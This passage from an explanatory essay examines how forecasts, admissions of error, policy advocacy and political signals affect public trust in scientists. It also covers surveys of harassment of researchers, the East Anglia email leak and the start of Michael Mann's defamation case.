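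Sagan admitted the error in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, where he wrote that little smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells had reached the stratosphere and "Asia was spared". He had been wrong about one step in the argument, how high the smoke would rise, but nuclear winter depends on the same step, so opponents could easily use Kuwait against the larger theory. Kuwait is weak evidence against nuclear winter, because scattered oil wells burn differently from a city. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach the stratosphere, and Yu and colleagues (2019) showed that sunlight heated the soot and lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months.

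No opinion poll appears to have measured trust in Sagan before and after either forecast. The usual evidence that his credibility suffered is a 1992 vote by members of the US National Academy of Sciences against admitting him. Many accounts blame that vote on envy of his fame, and the academy gave him a medal two years later for using science for the public good. The vote also measured his credibility with senior scientists, while a television audience may never have noticed that the Kuwaiti forecast failed.

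### Half a million deaths if nobody did anything

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report that they had already shared with the British government. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody took any precautions. The main inputs came from early data on the outbreak in China. Each infected person would infect 2.4 others on average, about 81% of the population would eventually catch the virus, and about 0.9% of those infected would die. In a population of 65 million, that is roughly half a million deaths.

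The report called this scenario unlikely because people would change their behaviour even without government orders. In its model, isolating the sick and shielding the elderly would roughly halve the deaths but still leave hospitals overwhelmed. Much stricter measures, repeated whenever cases rose, could keep deaths to the tens of thousands or fewer. On 23 March the government ordered a lockdown.

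Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the new measures, deaths might stay below 20,000. This figure was for a different scenario from his earlier one, but some commentators took it as a confession that he had been wrong by a factor of 25. The projection for the path Britain actually took proved too low. The United Kingdom had passed 40,000 deaths by June, and within three years the virus appeared on more than 200,000 death certificates.

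A better criticism of the projection of 510,000 deaths is that comparing a lockdown with no change in behaviour makes the lockdown look more effective than it was, since people were bound to react to full hospitals by staying at home. Sweden relied much more on voluntary measures and had far fewer deaths than a do-nothing model would imply, although it fared worse in 2020 than its Nordic neighbours. Flaxman and colleagues, from the same Imperial group, calculated in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven countries. Their model attributed nearly all of the slowing of the virus to those measures, so it could not show how much people would have done voluntarily.

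Any warning that works can later look unnecessary. If the owner repairs a dam after hearing an engineer's estimate of the risk, and the dam then stands for thirty years, a sceptic can say that the repairs were a waste of money. Nobody can check what would have happened to that dam without them, but comparing many similar dams would show whether repairs helped. Suppose that each of 100 dams has a one in eight chance of failing, and that owners repair half of them, which cuts the risk for those dams to one in fifty. About six of the unrepaired dams would fail, and about one of the repaired ones. Researchers can't make this comparison for a pandemic or a nuclear war, because they don't have dozens of similar cases in which nobody acted on the warning.

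A speaker can at least make the misreading harder by putting the condition before the number. A headline writer can cut "Half a million people could die if nobody changes anything" by stopping early, which is harder to do when the sentence starts with "If nobody changes anything". Giving the figure for the recommended course of action at the same time also helps, so that a later, lower number doesn't look like a retreat.

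There is no good measurement of how the projection affected trust in Ferguson or his team. Any poll taken after early May 2020 would also have picked up reactions to his breach of the lockdown rules.

### Whether admitting an error restores trust

Researchers tend to fear that a public admission of error will ruin them. Hansen refused to write a clarification of his 1988 testimony partly for this reason. The experiments suggest that this fear is exaggerated, at least for ordinary scientific mistakes.

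Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults about imaginary scientists whose findings had or had not held up when others repeated the work. People's opinions depended more on how a scientist responded to the new evidence than on whether the original finding was true. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports two experiments with 702 people, in which researchers who criticised their own earlier work and intended to reform their methods seemed more trustworthy than researchers who did neither. In the second experiment, much of the difference arose because people rated researchers who refused to criticise themselves as less trustworthy.

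It also matters who reveals the mistake. In *Disclose your flaws!* (2016), Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme showed readers a blog post by a scientist whose study had a flaw. Readers rated his integrity and goodwill higher when he pointed out the flaw himself than when another expert did, but they thought him less expert once they knew about it. Admitting a flaw therefore seems to lower a scientist's perceived competence while protecting his reputation for integrity and goodwill. This trade-off favors most scientists, since audiences already rate their competence highly.

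*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to the mask reversal. When descriptions of pandemic advice emphasised that it had changed, people thought less of scientists and health authorities. This effect disappeared in a second study, with 1,399 people, when participants first received a short notice that guidance would change as scientists learned more. The American nuclear industry's "it may change" was a forewarning of this kind, and the result agrees with the experiments on overturned vaccine claims.

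The mistakes in all these studies had not harmed the participants. Mr Sato had let his grandchildren play in fallout, and he seems unlikely to react like someone marking an invented blogger out of seven. People with real grievances may want someone to acknowledge what happened to them before explaining the science. Abel Gonzalez, an Argentine radiation adviser who worked on the assessment of Chernobyl, told a conference on Fukushima that experts have to begin by telling people they are right to be angry. John Stein, who ran the American government's seafood safety programme after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said that independent tests by outside experts had helped people believe his agency's results. Katsukawa saw the same thing in Japan, where the government regained some credibility after Greenpeace measured the radiation in the air and got matching figures. These are practitioners'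 impressions, but they suggest that an expert the public no longer trusts may need help from someone it does.

### Does false reassurance cost more than false alarm?

There are good reasons to expect false reassurance to damage trust in an expert more than a false alarm does. People who act on a false reassurance may be harmed, and they will remember who advised them. They may also suspect a motive, since governments and companies usually benefit from calm. A false alarm leaves most people relieved, and many forget it.

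An expert's warning can cause harm that the expert never sees. Kuroda cites 2,038 deaths in Fukushima prefecture by March 2016 that officials classed as disaster-related, from causes such as exhaustion and declining health. The evacuation contributed to many of them. Whether more people should have stayed is disputed. But an expert who urges families to leave a place that is safe enough can shorten lives, and few of the relatives will blame the expert.

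Repeated false alarms can also be deadly. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different records of unnecessary warnings. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. Forecasters issue thousands of tornado warnings, so this is much stronger evidence than any single famous case. But the study concerns an institution that repeatedly warns the same people, and its findings may not apply to a researcher who speaks publicly about one danger.

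The four cases can't settle the question. In Japan, trust fell by 10 to 18 points after reassurance failed, but several other causes were also at work. Trust did not fall immediately after the mask reversal. Of the warnings, nuclear winter remains untested, and the condition attached to the Imperial projection was never met. The Kuwaiti smoke is the only clear false alarm, and nobody polled the public about it, so its effect on trust is unknown.

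The cases also differ in who was speaking and how close the danger was. The reassurance came mostly from officials, or from experts they had invited, and it reached people who were in danger that week. Sagan was an independent academic warning Americans about smoke over Asia. Even if trust had fallen further in Japan than in America, those differences might have been the reason, rather than the direction of the error. A fair test would compare errors in both directions by one kind of speaker about one kind of danger, with polls before and after each. Weather and flood forecasting could probably supply enough cases, but dangers that arise once in a generation are too rare.

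## Whether recommending a policy costs credibility

A presenter will eventually ask the engineer from the dam example what the owner should do. If she says he should lower the water level before winter, she has moved from reporting findings to advocacy. Many scientists expect the public to trust her less after that, and perhaps other engineers too.

John Kotcher, a former communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, told Eos, an earth science magazine, that scientific fields exert "a lot of normative pressure against anything that could be construed as advocacy". According to Messling and colleagues, climate scientists worry about their standing with other scientists as well as with the public. Many advocate anyway. *Trust in climate science and climate scientists* (Cologna, Kotcher and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 92 scientists from the United Nations climate panel,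 in which two-thirds said they engaged in climate advocacy and a quarter had joined demonstrations.

In experiments, scientists who recommend a policy usually lose little or no credibility with the public, although recommending an unpopular measure can lower it. This suggests that the fear of losing the public's trust is exaggerated. Scientists lose more credibility when they reveal support for a political party, especially among people who support the other one. The fear of losing colleagues' respect remains largely untested, because nearly all the raters in these experiments are members of the public.

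### One scientist and six Facebook posts

Kotcher and colleagues reported the best-known test, the 2014 experiment with the invented Dr Wilson, in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). Each participant saw one of six versions of a Facebook post in which Wilson promoted an interview he had given. The mildest version reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. Another described the risks of climate change, a third weighed up possible policies, and a fourth called for action without saying what kind. The last two recommended specific policies, one to limit emissions from coal-fired power plants and the other to build more nuclear plants.

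Only the nuclear version lowered Wilson's credibility, and according to Eos the drop was slight. Even then, trust in climate scientists in general did not fall. Since the coal version also recommended a policy, participants were probably reacting to nuclear power rather than to the act of recommending. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he recommended anything, so keeping to the facts would not have won them over.

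The experiment was a mild test of whether advocacy hurts a scientist's credibility. One of the researchers explained in The Conversation that participants never saw the interview and considered all six posts more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist. The researchers thought a woman or a non-white scientist might have had less freedom to advocate.

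In a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, which van Sebille and colleagues summarise, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said, when asked directly, that climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. The study also found a drop in perceived objectivity, but not in perceived honesty. That drop could matter a great deal to an engineer whom a court later asks for a neutral opinion, though it may not matter to a campaigner.

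People who approve of advocacy in general may be thinking of policies they like. A researcher on the 2021 study conceded in Scientific American that the public is less keen on scientists promoting particular plans, and that worries about losing trust by doing so "may not be entirely wrong".

### The professor who removed his garden tiles

In the Dutch experiment with the invented professor, van Sebille and colleagues added the recommendation to an ordinary piece of science writing. They started with an answer about garden tiles from KlimaatHelpdesk, a Dutch website where scientists answer the public's questions about climate. They shortened it to 331 words and put the professor's name on it. This neutral version explained that large cities would be about 0.5°C cooler if every garden were green.

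The advocate's version added about a hundred words. In it, the professor mentioned that he had recently removed his own tiles, used phrases such as "As a scientist, I believe", admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate, and told everyone to get rid of their tiles. In January 2025 the team randomly assigned each reader one version and analysed 996 responses. Readers saw either a bar chart or a stock photograph with the text, but this made no reliable difference to the professor's credibility.

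The advocate scored slightly higher, by no more than about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The team had predicted no difference. He gained most on sensitivity, while ratings of his expertise, competence and trustworthiness did not reliably change. The overall gain was statistically reliable when the team compared the two texts and ignored the pictures, but no two of the four combinations of text and picture differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

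Advocacy also divided readers a little. Those most concerned about climate change rated the advocate higher than the neutral professor, and those least concerned rated him lower. The average effect therefore depends on the audience. This one was fairly worried, with a mean concern score of 4.9 out of 7, and an audience of climate sceptics might have rated the advocate slightly lower than the neutral professor.

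The recommendation did not make readers more inclined to act overall. Among readers with mostly tiled gardens, who had the most to change, the neutral text seemed to work slightly better, though this could easily be chance.

It is also unclear what raised the professor's ratings. His advocacy came with a personal story and evidence that he followed his own advice, and either might have helped him without any recommendation. Few people feel strongly about paving, and keen gardeners may have been more likely to agree to take part. The experiment shows that a scientist can recommend something harmless without losing credibility, but it provides little evidence about contested risks.

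### Which measure the scientist recommends

Beall and colleagues tested more divisive proposals by giving 2,453 Americans an extract from a newspaper article in which Dr Wilson described a danger, either alone or with a mild or controversial proposal. The figures below show how each proposal changed his credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) published these figures in a correction after finding errors in their data. Their conclusions did not change.

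| Danger | Mild proposal | Change | Controversial proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand-washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 | Limits on coastal development | +0.26 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30 | Mandatory climate legislation | −0.01 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medicinal use | −0.17 |

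Only the changes larger than a quarter of a point were statistically reliable. Three of those four were gains, perhaps because people who have just read about a danger want to know what to do about it. Compulsory flu shots were the only proposal that clearly reduced Wilson's credibility.

Controversy alone doesn't explain that loss. Participants rated the two proposals about equally controversial (3.64 out of 5 for flu and 3.51 for climate), but the climate proposal didn't reduce credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest that compulsory vaccination felt more personal because it would apply to everyone, whereas few people own coastal land. The dam engineer might therefore lose little credibility by telling the owner to repair a gate, but more by telling families downstream to move.

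Other research supports this. According to the 2024 review by Cologna and colleagues, Risa Palm and colleagues found that Republicans and independents trusted climate scientists less when they recommended changes in personal behaviour rather than new policies, while Democrats' trust did not change. The Dutch professor also recommended a change in personal behaviour, but removing a few tiles at home is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a car.

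The review also describes two Swiss studies and a German one in which people's trust in a scientist who advocated a policy depended on whether they already supported it. This helps explain why general calls for action are safe. Almost anyone can agree that a danger should be addressed, but some people will oppose any specific measure. Specific recommendations are also more useful to decision-makers, so a researcher who sticks to general goals may keep her credibility but give them little guidance.

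### Party signals

None of these proposals revealed how the scientist voted. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) tested what happens when scientists make their politics obvious. They first examined the Twitter accounts of 97,737 American academics. Between 2016 and 2022, 44% of these academics took a side on at least one of five political issues, including abortion and immigration, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

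The team then showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists each. The profiles varied at random in gender, field, seniority and university, and each included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that signalled the scientist's politics. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table compares each rating with that of a politically neutral scientist.

| Scientist's politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
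|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The neutral scientist did best overall, and stronger political signals brought larger penalties. A second experiment with 2,000 people produced almost the same results. Some of the penalty for strong Republicans may come from the content of their particular tweet, because real tweets differ in more than party. However, 135 journalists who saw only the biographies still rated the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist, and were 40% less willing to feature an opinion piece by such a scientist in a newsletter. They rated the strong Democrat only 5% less credible, a difference that could be chance. About 62% of the journalists were liberal, so the gap probably reflects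 that group more than the two parties, but it still matters to researchers because journalists decide whom to call.

Scientists can lose credibility even when they don't reveal their party. In another test, all the profiles were of economists, some of whom shared research on a politically charged subject without signaling a party. Participants whose views clashed with the research found those economists less credible. But the scientists most afraid of speaking may be overestimating the danger, since 128 scientists the team surveyed expected a larger penalty for political expression than the experiment had found.

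Institutions can also lose credibility. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and gave the rest news about the journal's design. Trump supporters who were told about the endorsement rated Nature 0.85 standard deviations lower on being well informed, a large effect, and 0.63 lower on being unbiased. The endorsement barely raised trust among Biden supporters.

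The loss also affected which articles people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. About 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for Nature's article, compared with 23% of those who had heard about the endorsement. The endorsement hardly changed views of Biden and Trump, so there was no sign that it won votes.

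How far such damage spreads to other scientists is less certain. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by about 0.15 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in Nature, but found weaker evidence for the wider effect. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) supports the wider effect. Its three experiments, with 6,281 people, showed participants excerpts from real endorsements and found that trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives. The participants in all these studies learned about the endorsements from the researchers. Many Americans probably never heard of Nature's endorsement, so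 the real damage in 2020 may have been much smaller.

The 2017 March for Science is one of the few real events that researchers have studied in this way. Organisers called it political but not partisan. The 2024 review reports that Matthew Motta found that liberals' opinion of scientists improved after the march and conservatives' worsened, while attitudes to scientific research changed little. Many conservatives may have seen it as a march against President Trump. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* (2026) cites a survey in which only one of 110 scientists at the march identified as a Republican.

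Pielke thinks individual scientists are entitled to take sides, but institutions should be much more reluctant to do so because they are supposed to serve everyone. He recalls asking Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why it never studied President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Press replied that about 60% of its members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed any report as biased. The story rests on Pielke's recollection two decades later, but it describes a harm that surveys of readers cannot measure. The signatories may have kept the public's trust and still made it harder for their academy to give advice.

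### Motives and expertise

Audiences also judge why a scientist is making a recommendation. In the experiment by Beall and colleagues, people rated Dr Wilson more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and less credible if they thought he was promoting himself. People who thought he wanted to persuade others did not rate him lower, and they rated him slightly higher on flu and climate change. But the researchers didn't assign these motives, so participants who already liked Wilson may have assumed the best of him.

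An earlier experiment by Anna Rabinovich and colleagues (2012) gives better evidence because the researchers controlled what participants expected. They led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly aim to inform and others to believe that they aim to persuade, then showed them an informative or a persuasive message. People trusted scientists more when the message matched the aim they expected. A persuasive message therefore reduced trust when people expected neutral information, a situation close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy.

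Scientists can limit the loss of trust by saying when they are moving from findings to opinions. In the German study, which included unpopular proposals such as a ban on domestic flights, clearly separating scientific claims from political ones increased trust among people who disliked the policy. The engineer could say, "My calculation gives a 5% to 20% chance of failure. Whether that justifies the cost of lowering the reservoir is a judgement, and I think it does." Listeners who reject her recommendation can then still accept her estimate.

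The scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues also considered it less acceptable for scientists to give opinions outside their expertise. Yet the study's American participants rated scientists no differently when a tweet's subject matched the scientist's discipline, although they gave more credit to full professors and scientists at prestigious universities. The Dutch professor also recommended financial aid for gardeners, which is a question for an economist, and still scored well.

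The two experiments are only weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because neither was designed to test it. The public may just be bad at noticing when researchers step outside their field. Colleagues notice quickly, and researchers are more likely to be wrong there, as an engineer might be when recommending a new tax to pay for dam repairs.

### Practising what you recommend

People may judge a scientist's recommendation by whether the scientist follows it. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2016) found that a large carbon footprint greatly reduced the credibility of a climate scientist who advised people to use less energy, and made participants less willing to cut their own use. Attari's team later found the same problem when scientists advocated government policies, but scientists who had since cut their emissions regained most of their lost credibility.

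People may reasonably trust a scientist less if she flies every week, because she may not believe the danger is as serious as she says, or may think that sacrifices are for other people. Neither affects whether her measurements are right, but most people can judge her flying much more easily than her measurements. Advocates don't need to live perfectly to be influential, however. The 2024 review describes a study by Gregg Sparkman and Attari in which advocates who lived extremely green lives were slightly less influential than those who lived moderately green ones.

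Neil Ferguson's resignation is the best-known case from the pandemic. Ferguson had led the Imperial College projection published a week before Britain's lockdown. On 5 May 2020 the Daily Telegraph reported that he had let a woman he was in a relationship with visit his home while the rules required households to stay apart. He resigned from the government's main scientific advisory group that evening. He said he had believed he was immune after recovering from the virus and isolating for almost two weeks, but he accepted that he had made an error of judgement and regretted undermining the message about social distancing.

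If Ferguson believed he was immune, the visits don't show how dangerous he thought the virus was. They still looked unfair to people who had obeyed the rules and missed funerals. The case also gave critics of the lockdown a reason to dismiss his model without discussing it. He continued his research at Imperial, and by the end of the year he was contributing to another government advisory group.

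Nobody appears to have measured how the story affected trust in scientists, but there are figures for a similar case later that month. Newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven his family about 260 miles during the lockdown. *The Cummings Effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used a survey already following tens of thousands of people and found that confidence in the government fell sharply in England within days. Cummings was not a scientist, and unlike Ferguson he kept his job, which probably made the reaction worse.

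### From one post to years in public

Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed Kotcher's findings in a commentary but warned scientists not to treat them as permission to say anything they like. He wanted them to think about the consequences for themselves, their colleagues and their audience, and pointed out that the public may misread what a scientist intends. His advice is sound because one-off experiments are a poor guide to the effects of speaking publicly for years.

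Real advocates build up a public record. Suppose that this year the engineer recommends repairing the dam, next year stricter inspections of all dams, and the year after that public ownership of private dams. Each proposal might do her credibility no harm by itself, but someone who has heard all three may decide that she belongs to a political camp and discount her next estimate of risk. A long record could also help her, because a viewer who has watched her give careful answers for years may forgive one proposal he dislikes.

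People in experiments also have to read what the researchers give them, whereas a real audience can leave. In the study by Alabrese and colleagues, Democrats were 69% less willing to read an opinion piece by a strongly Republican scientist than one by a neutral scientist, and Republicans were 30% less willing to read one by a strongly Democratic scientist. A scientist who signals a party allegiance may gradually lose the readers who disagree with her, and she might not notice because those who remain would still approve of her.

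Any loss of credibility has to be weighed against what advocacy achieves, and evidence of its effects is thin. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) asked 2,856 Americans to read about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. Contrary to the team's predictions, this did not reduce participants' support for oil and gas drilling. But such experiments test whether one message can change public opinion. A private recommendation to the dam's owner, who can order the repairs himself, might achieve much more.

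James Hansen has campaigned for years for a fee on carbon emissions and for more nuclear power, and police have arrested him at protests. No poll seems to have tracked trust in him since 1988, though one would be more informative than another experiment with Dr Wilson. *Preregistration* (2026) describes a large American experiment on trust in climate scientists, but even there the plan is to question participants again only once, after about a week.

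## Harassment and organised attacks on researchers who speak

People who dislike a real researcher can threaten her, complain to her employer or take her to court, whereas those who disliked the invented Dr Wilson could only give him low marks on a questionnaire. Very few viewers would do any of this, but a national television audience is so large that those few can still send hundreds of messages.

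### How common attacks are

In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* (Van Noorden, 2021) reports that 15% had received death threats and 22% threats of physical or sexual violence. Times Higher Education reported that more than 40% had suffered emotional or psychological distress, 30% felt their reputation had suffered, and six said someone had physically attacked them. Yet 85% called their dealings with the media always or mostly positive. These findings are compatible because the abuse generally came from strangers after an interview, not from the journalist.

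Van Noorden, Nature's features editor, warns that respondents to the journal's survey selected themselves by answering an emailed invitation. The Australian Science Media Centre, whose questionnaire Nature adapted, heard from only 50 scientists. About one in five of them had received threats of death or violence.

Other surveys covered different groups. In 2022 the journal *Science* surveyed researchers who had published on COVID-19, whether or not they had spoken in public, and Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* summarises the results. Global Witness's *Global Hating* (2023) reports the campaign group's survey of climate scientists. *From visibility to vulnerability* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026) analyses replies from scientists whom Spain's science media centre had used as sources. *Stress and Quits Among Intimidated Scientists* (Peetz, Murray and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people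 who had published on climate, food and plants, or astronomy.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported some kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | 321 who had spoken about COVID-19 | 81% |
| Australian Science Media Centre | 50 who had spoken about COVID-19 | 62% |
| Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández | 237 sources for a science media centre | 51% |
| Peetz and colleagues | 2,086 published researchers | 41% |
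| Global Witness | 468 climate scientists | 39% |
| Science | 510 published COVID-19 researchers | 38% |

These percentages measure different things. For example, Global Witness asked only about online abuse, while Peetz and colleagues also counted intimidation by managers and co-workers.

Low response rates are a bigger problem. Science invited 9,585 researchers and heard from about 5%. The 38% who reported an attack amount to roughly 194 people. If nobody who ignored the survey had been attacked, the true rate would be 2%. It could also be higher than 38%, if people who had received a lot of abuse had stopped opening emails from strangers.

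Comparisons within a single survey are somewhat safer, and they suggest that visibility attracts abuse. Among the climate scientists, the rate of reported online harassment was 39% overall and 49% for those with more than ten papers, according to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023). It was 73% for those who appeared in the media at least once a month, according to The Story Exchange's *Online abuse and death threats*. *Science* also found more harassment among researchers who received more public attention.

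The surveys give clearer evidence that women and men receive different kinds of abuse than that women receive more of it. In Spain, 56.9% of women and 46.2% of men reported an attack, but the survey included only about 100 women and 130 men, so a gap of that size could be chance. Women more often had their competence questioned, and men their integrity. About nine women had received comments on their appearance, compared with one man. Among climate scientists who had suffered abuse, 34% of women said that it often targeted their sex or gender, compared with 3% of men. Threats of physical violence were almost equally common, reported by 19% of women and 16% of men.

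*Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an American survey of 359 physicians and biomedical scientists, found that among those who had experienced harassment, 67% of women and 13% of men said some of it was about their gender. *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse* cites a survey from early 2019, before the pandemic, in which 23% of 464 American physicians reported personal attacks on social media, mainly over subjects such as vaccines, guns and abortion.

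### Criticism and abuse

Some of the attacks reported in these surveys may have been fair criticism put rudely. Among the climate scientists who reported abuse, 91% said it targeted their work. The figures for threats are easier to interpret, because a death threat is never fair criticism.

Suppose the engineer from the dam example gets four emails after a television interview. The first says her estimate is worthless because she ignored a newer survey of the dam. The second asks whether the repair firm pays her. The third, copied to her head of department, demands that she be fired. The fourth gives her home address and tells her to be careful on the drive to work.

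She should answer the first two, however unpleasant their tone, because either could reveal a real problem. How to treat the third depends on its content, since her employer needs to hear about faked data but not about a viewer's dislike of her conclusions. The fourth is a matter for the police. She can ask whether the sender wants her to answer a point or to stop speaking. Van Noorden thinks scientists in public life should expect and invite criticism. In *Walking the line*, Egelhofer, Mede and colleagues (2026) warn that efforts to curb harassment could also silence useful feedback from the public.

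### How organised campaigns work

Much abuse is spontaneous. Someone sees an interview, gets angry and sends a message. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* describes an extreme case in which a man asked a sheriff to supply weapons and a venue for a duel with a local health officer who had never met him.

An organised campaign has an aim, such as getting a researcher dismissed or discrediting a field before an important decision, and it can last for years. *Beware of anti-woke campaigners’ attack playbook* (van der Linden and Jagolinzer, 2026) lists cherry-picked evidence, the targeting of minorities and coordinated harassment among the typical tactics. Climate scientists have faced such campaigns for decades, and AI safety advocates faced one in 2026. Spontaneous and organised abuse can be hard to tell apart, because a commentator with a large following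 may set off thousands of messages just by naming someone.

Campaigners can use records requests to obtain private messages or to waste a researcher's time. Many countries let anyone ask a public university for documents, and journalists have exposed wrongdoing this way. But in July 2009 the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England received 58 requests in less than a week, many nearly identical. Government officials can demand far more. In 2010 Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, who rejected the scientific consensus on climate change, demanded a wide range of records about five grant applications by the climate scientist Michael Mann, who had left the University of Virginia five years earlier. The state's supreme court ruled in 2012 that Cuccinelli had no authority to do this.

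It is easy to complain to a researcher's employer. Van Noorden reports that people angry with COVID-19 researchers contacted the researchers' employers, students and relatives. A university generally has to investigate an accusation of misconduct, even one that turns out to be baseless, and a researcher's temporary contract may end before the investigation does.

Companies can also sue. In 2007 the British cardiologist Peter Wilmshurst told a journalist about his doubts over a trial of a heart device, and the American manufacturer, NMT Medical, sued him for libel in England over his comments. The case lasted until 2011, when the company went out of business. Wilmshurst never lost in court, but he spent more than three years at risk of financial ruin.

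Governments can threaten a researcher's right to enter or stay in a country. In May 2025 the US State Department announced that it would bar foreigners who study misinformation and content moderation, and later extended the policy to deportation. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) describes a young computer scientist who stopped travelling and changed research topic because of the policy. A federal court blocked the policy in July 2026.

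Nearly every researcher has a funder, so the easiest accusation to make is that a researcher is speaking out for the money. Audiences take this accusation seriously because it can be true.

### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009 someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, copied more than 1,000 emails spanning thirteen years and about 3,000 other documents, and put them online. This happened a few weeks before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate agreement, and bloggers who doubted global warming quickly picked out the most damaging phrases. The police concluded that the attack had come from outside the university over the internet, but they never identified the culprit. Someone released about 5,000 more emails in 2011.

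The most famous phrases came from a 1999 email in which the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" in a graph "to hide the decline". Many people took this to mean that he had concealed a fall in global temperature, although 1998 had been the hottest year on record. The decline was in the wood density of certain tree rings, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. After about 1960, the density fell while thermometers showed warming. "Mike" was Michael Mann, and his "trick" was to plot thermometer readings alongside the older estimates.

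This explanation only partly excuses the graph, which Jones had prepared for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. He had cut off the tree-ring data at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings. Anyone looking at the cover would have thought that tree rings tracked temperature well up to the present. If they had stopped doing so in 1960, a reader might reasonably ask how well they had tracked it in 1400.

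In another much-quoted email, Kevin Trenberth, who had worked on the causes of the 1988 drought, wrote that scientists could not account for the recent lack of warming and that "it is a travesty that we can't". In context, he was complaining that instruments were too poor to show where the heat was going from year to year, and he had published the same complaint.

Other emails look bad even in context. Jones told Mann that he would keep two papers out of the next report by the United Nations climate panel, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". The report cited both papers. In 2008, after a records request, Jones asked Mann to delete emails about the panel's work and to get a colleague to do the same.

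None of the several British and American inquiries found fraud or scientific misconduct. In March 2010 a House of Commons committee accepted that "trick" was scientists' slang for a neat method, but it criticised the university for supporting a culture of withholding information. In April a panel under Lord Oxburgh examined eleven of the unit's papers and found no deliberate malpractice, but it was surprised that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics had not worked more closely with statisticians.

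The longest British inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in July that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. To check whether the unit could have distorted the temperature record, Russell's team downloaded public data, wrote its own program and got similar results in less than two days. But the inquiry called the 1999 graph misleading because nobody had explained how Jones made it, and it found a consistent pattern of failing to be open. The deputy information commissioner had already said that the university had not dealt with some requests as the law required.

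Polls suggest that the emails damaged trust among a minority of Americans. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) uses a survey taken about six weeks after the release. In that survey, 74% of respondents trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming, down from 83% in late 2008. Only 29% had heard of the emails, and about half of those who had followed the story said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists. The loss of trust was mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views.

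The emails cannot explain all of the change in American opinion. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, a month before the release. In Britain, a BBC poll in February 2010 found that most people who had heard news stories about flaws in climate science had not changed their minds. Among those who had, slightly more had become more convinced of the risks than less convinced.

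The effect on Jones was much more severe. He stepped aside as director during the inquiries, received death threats and later said he had thought about killing himself. The last British inquiry largely cleared him nearly eight months after the first headlines, when far fewer people were paying attention.

### Michael Mann's lawsuit

In 2012 Rand Simberg wrote on the website of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that Mann had "molested and tortured data", and compared him to a convicted child abuser who had worked at the same university. Mark Steyn quoted this on National Review magazine's website and called Mann's best-known graph fraudulent. Mann sued both writers and both organisations for defamation.

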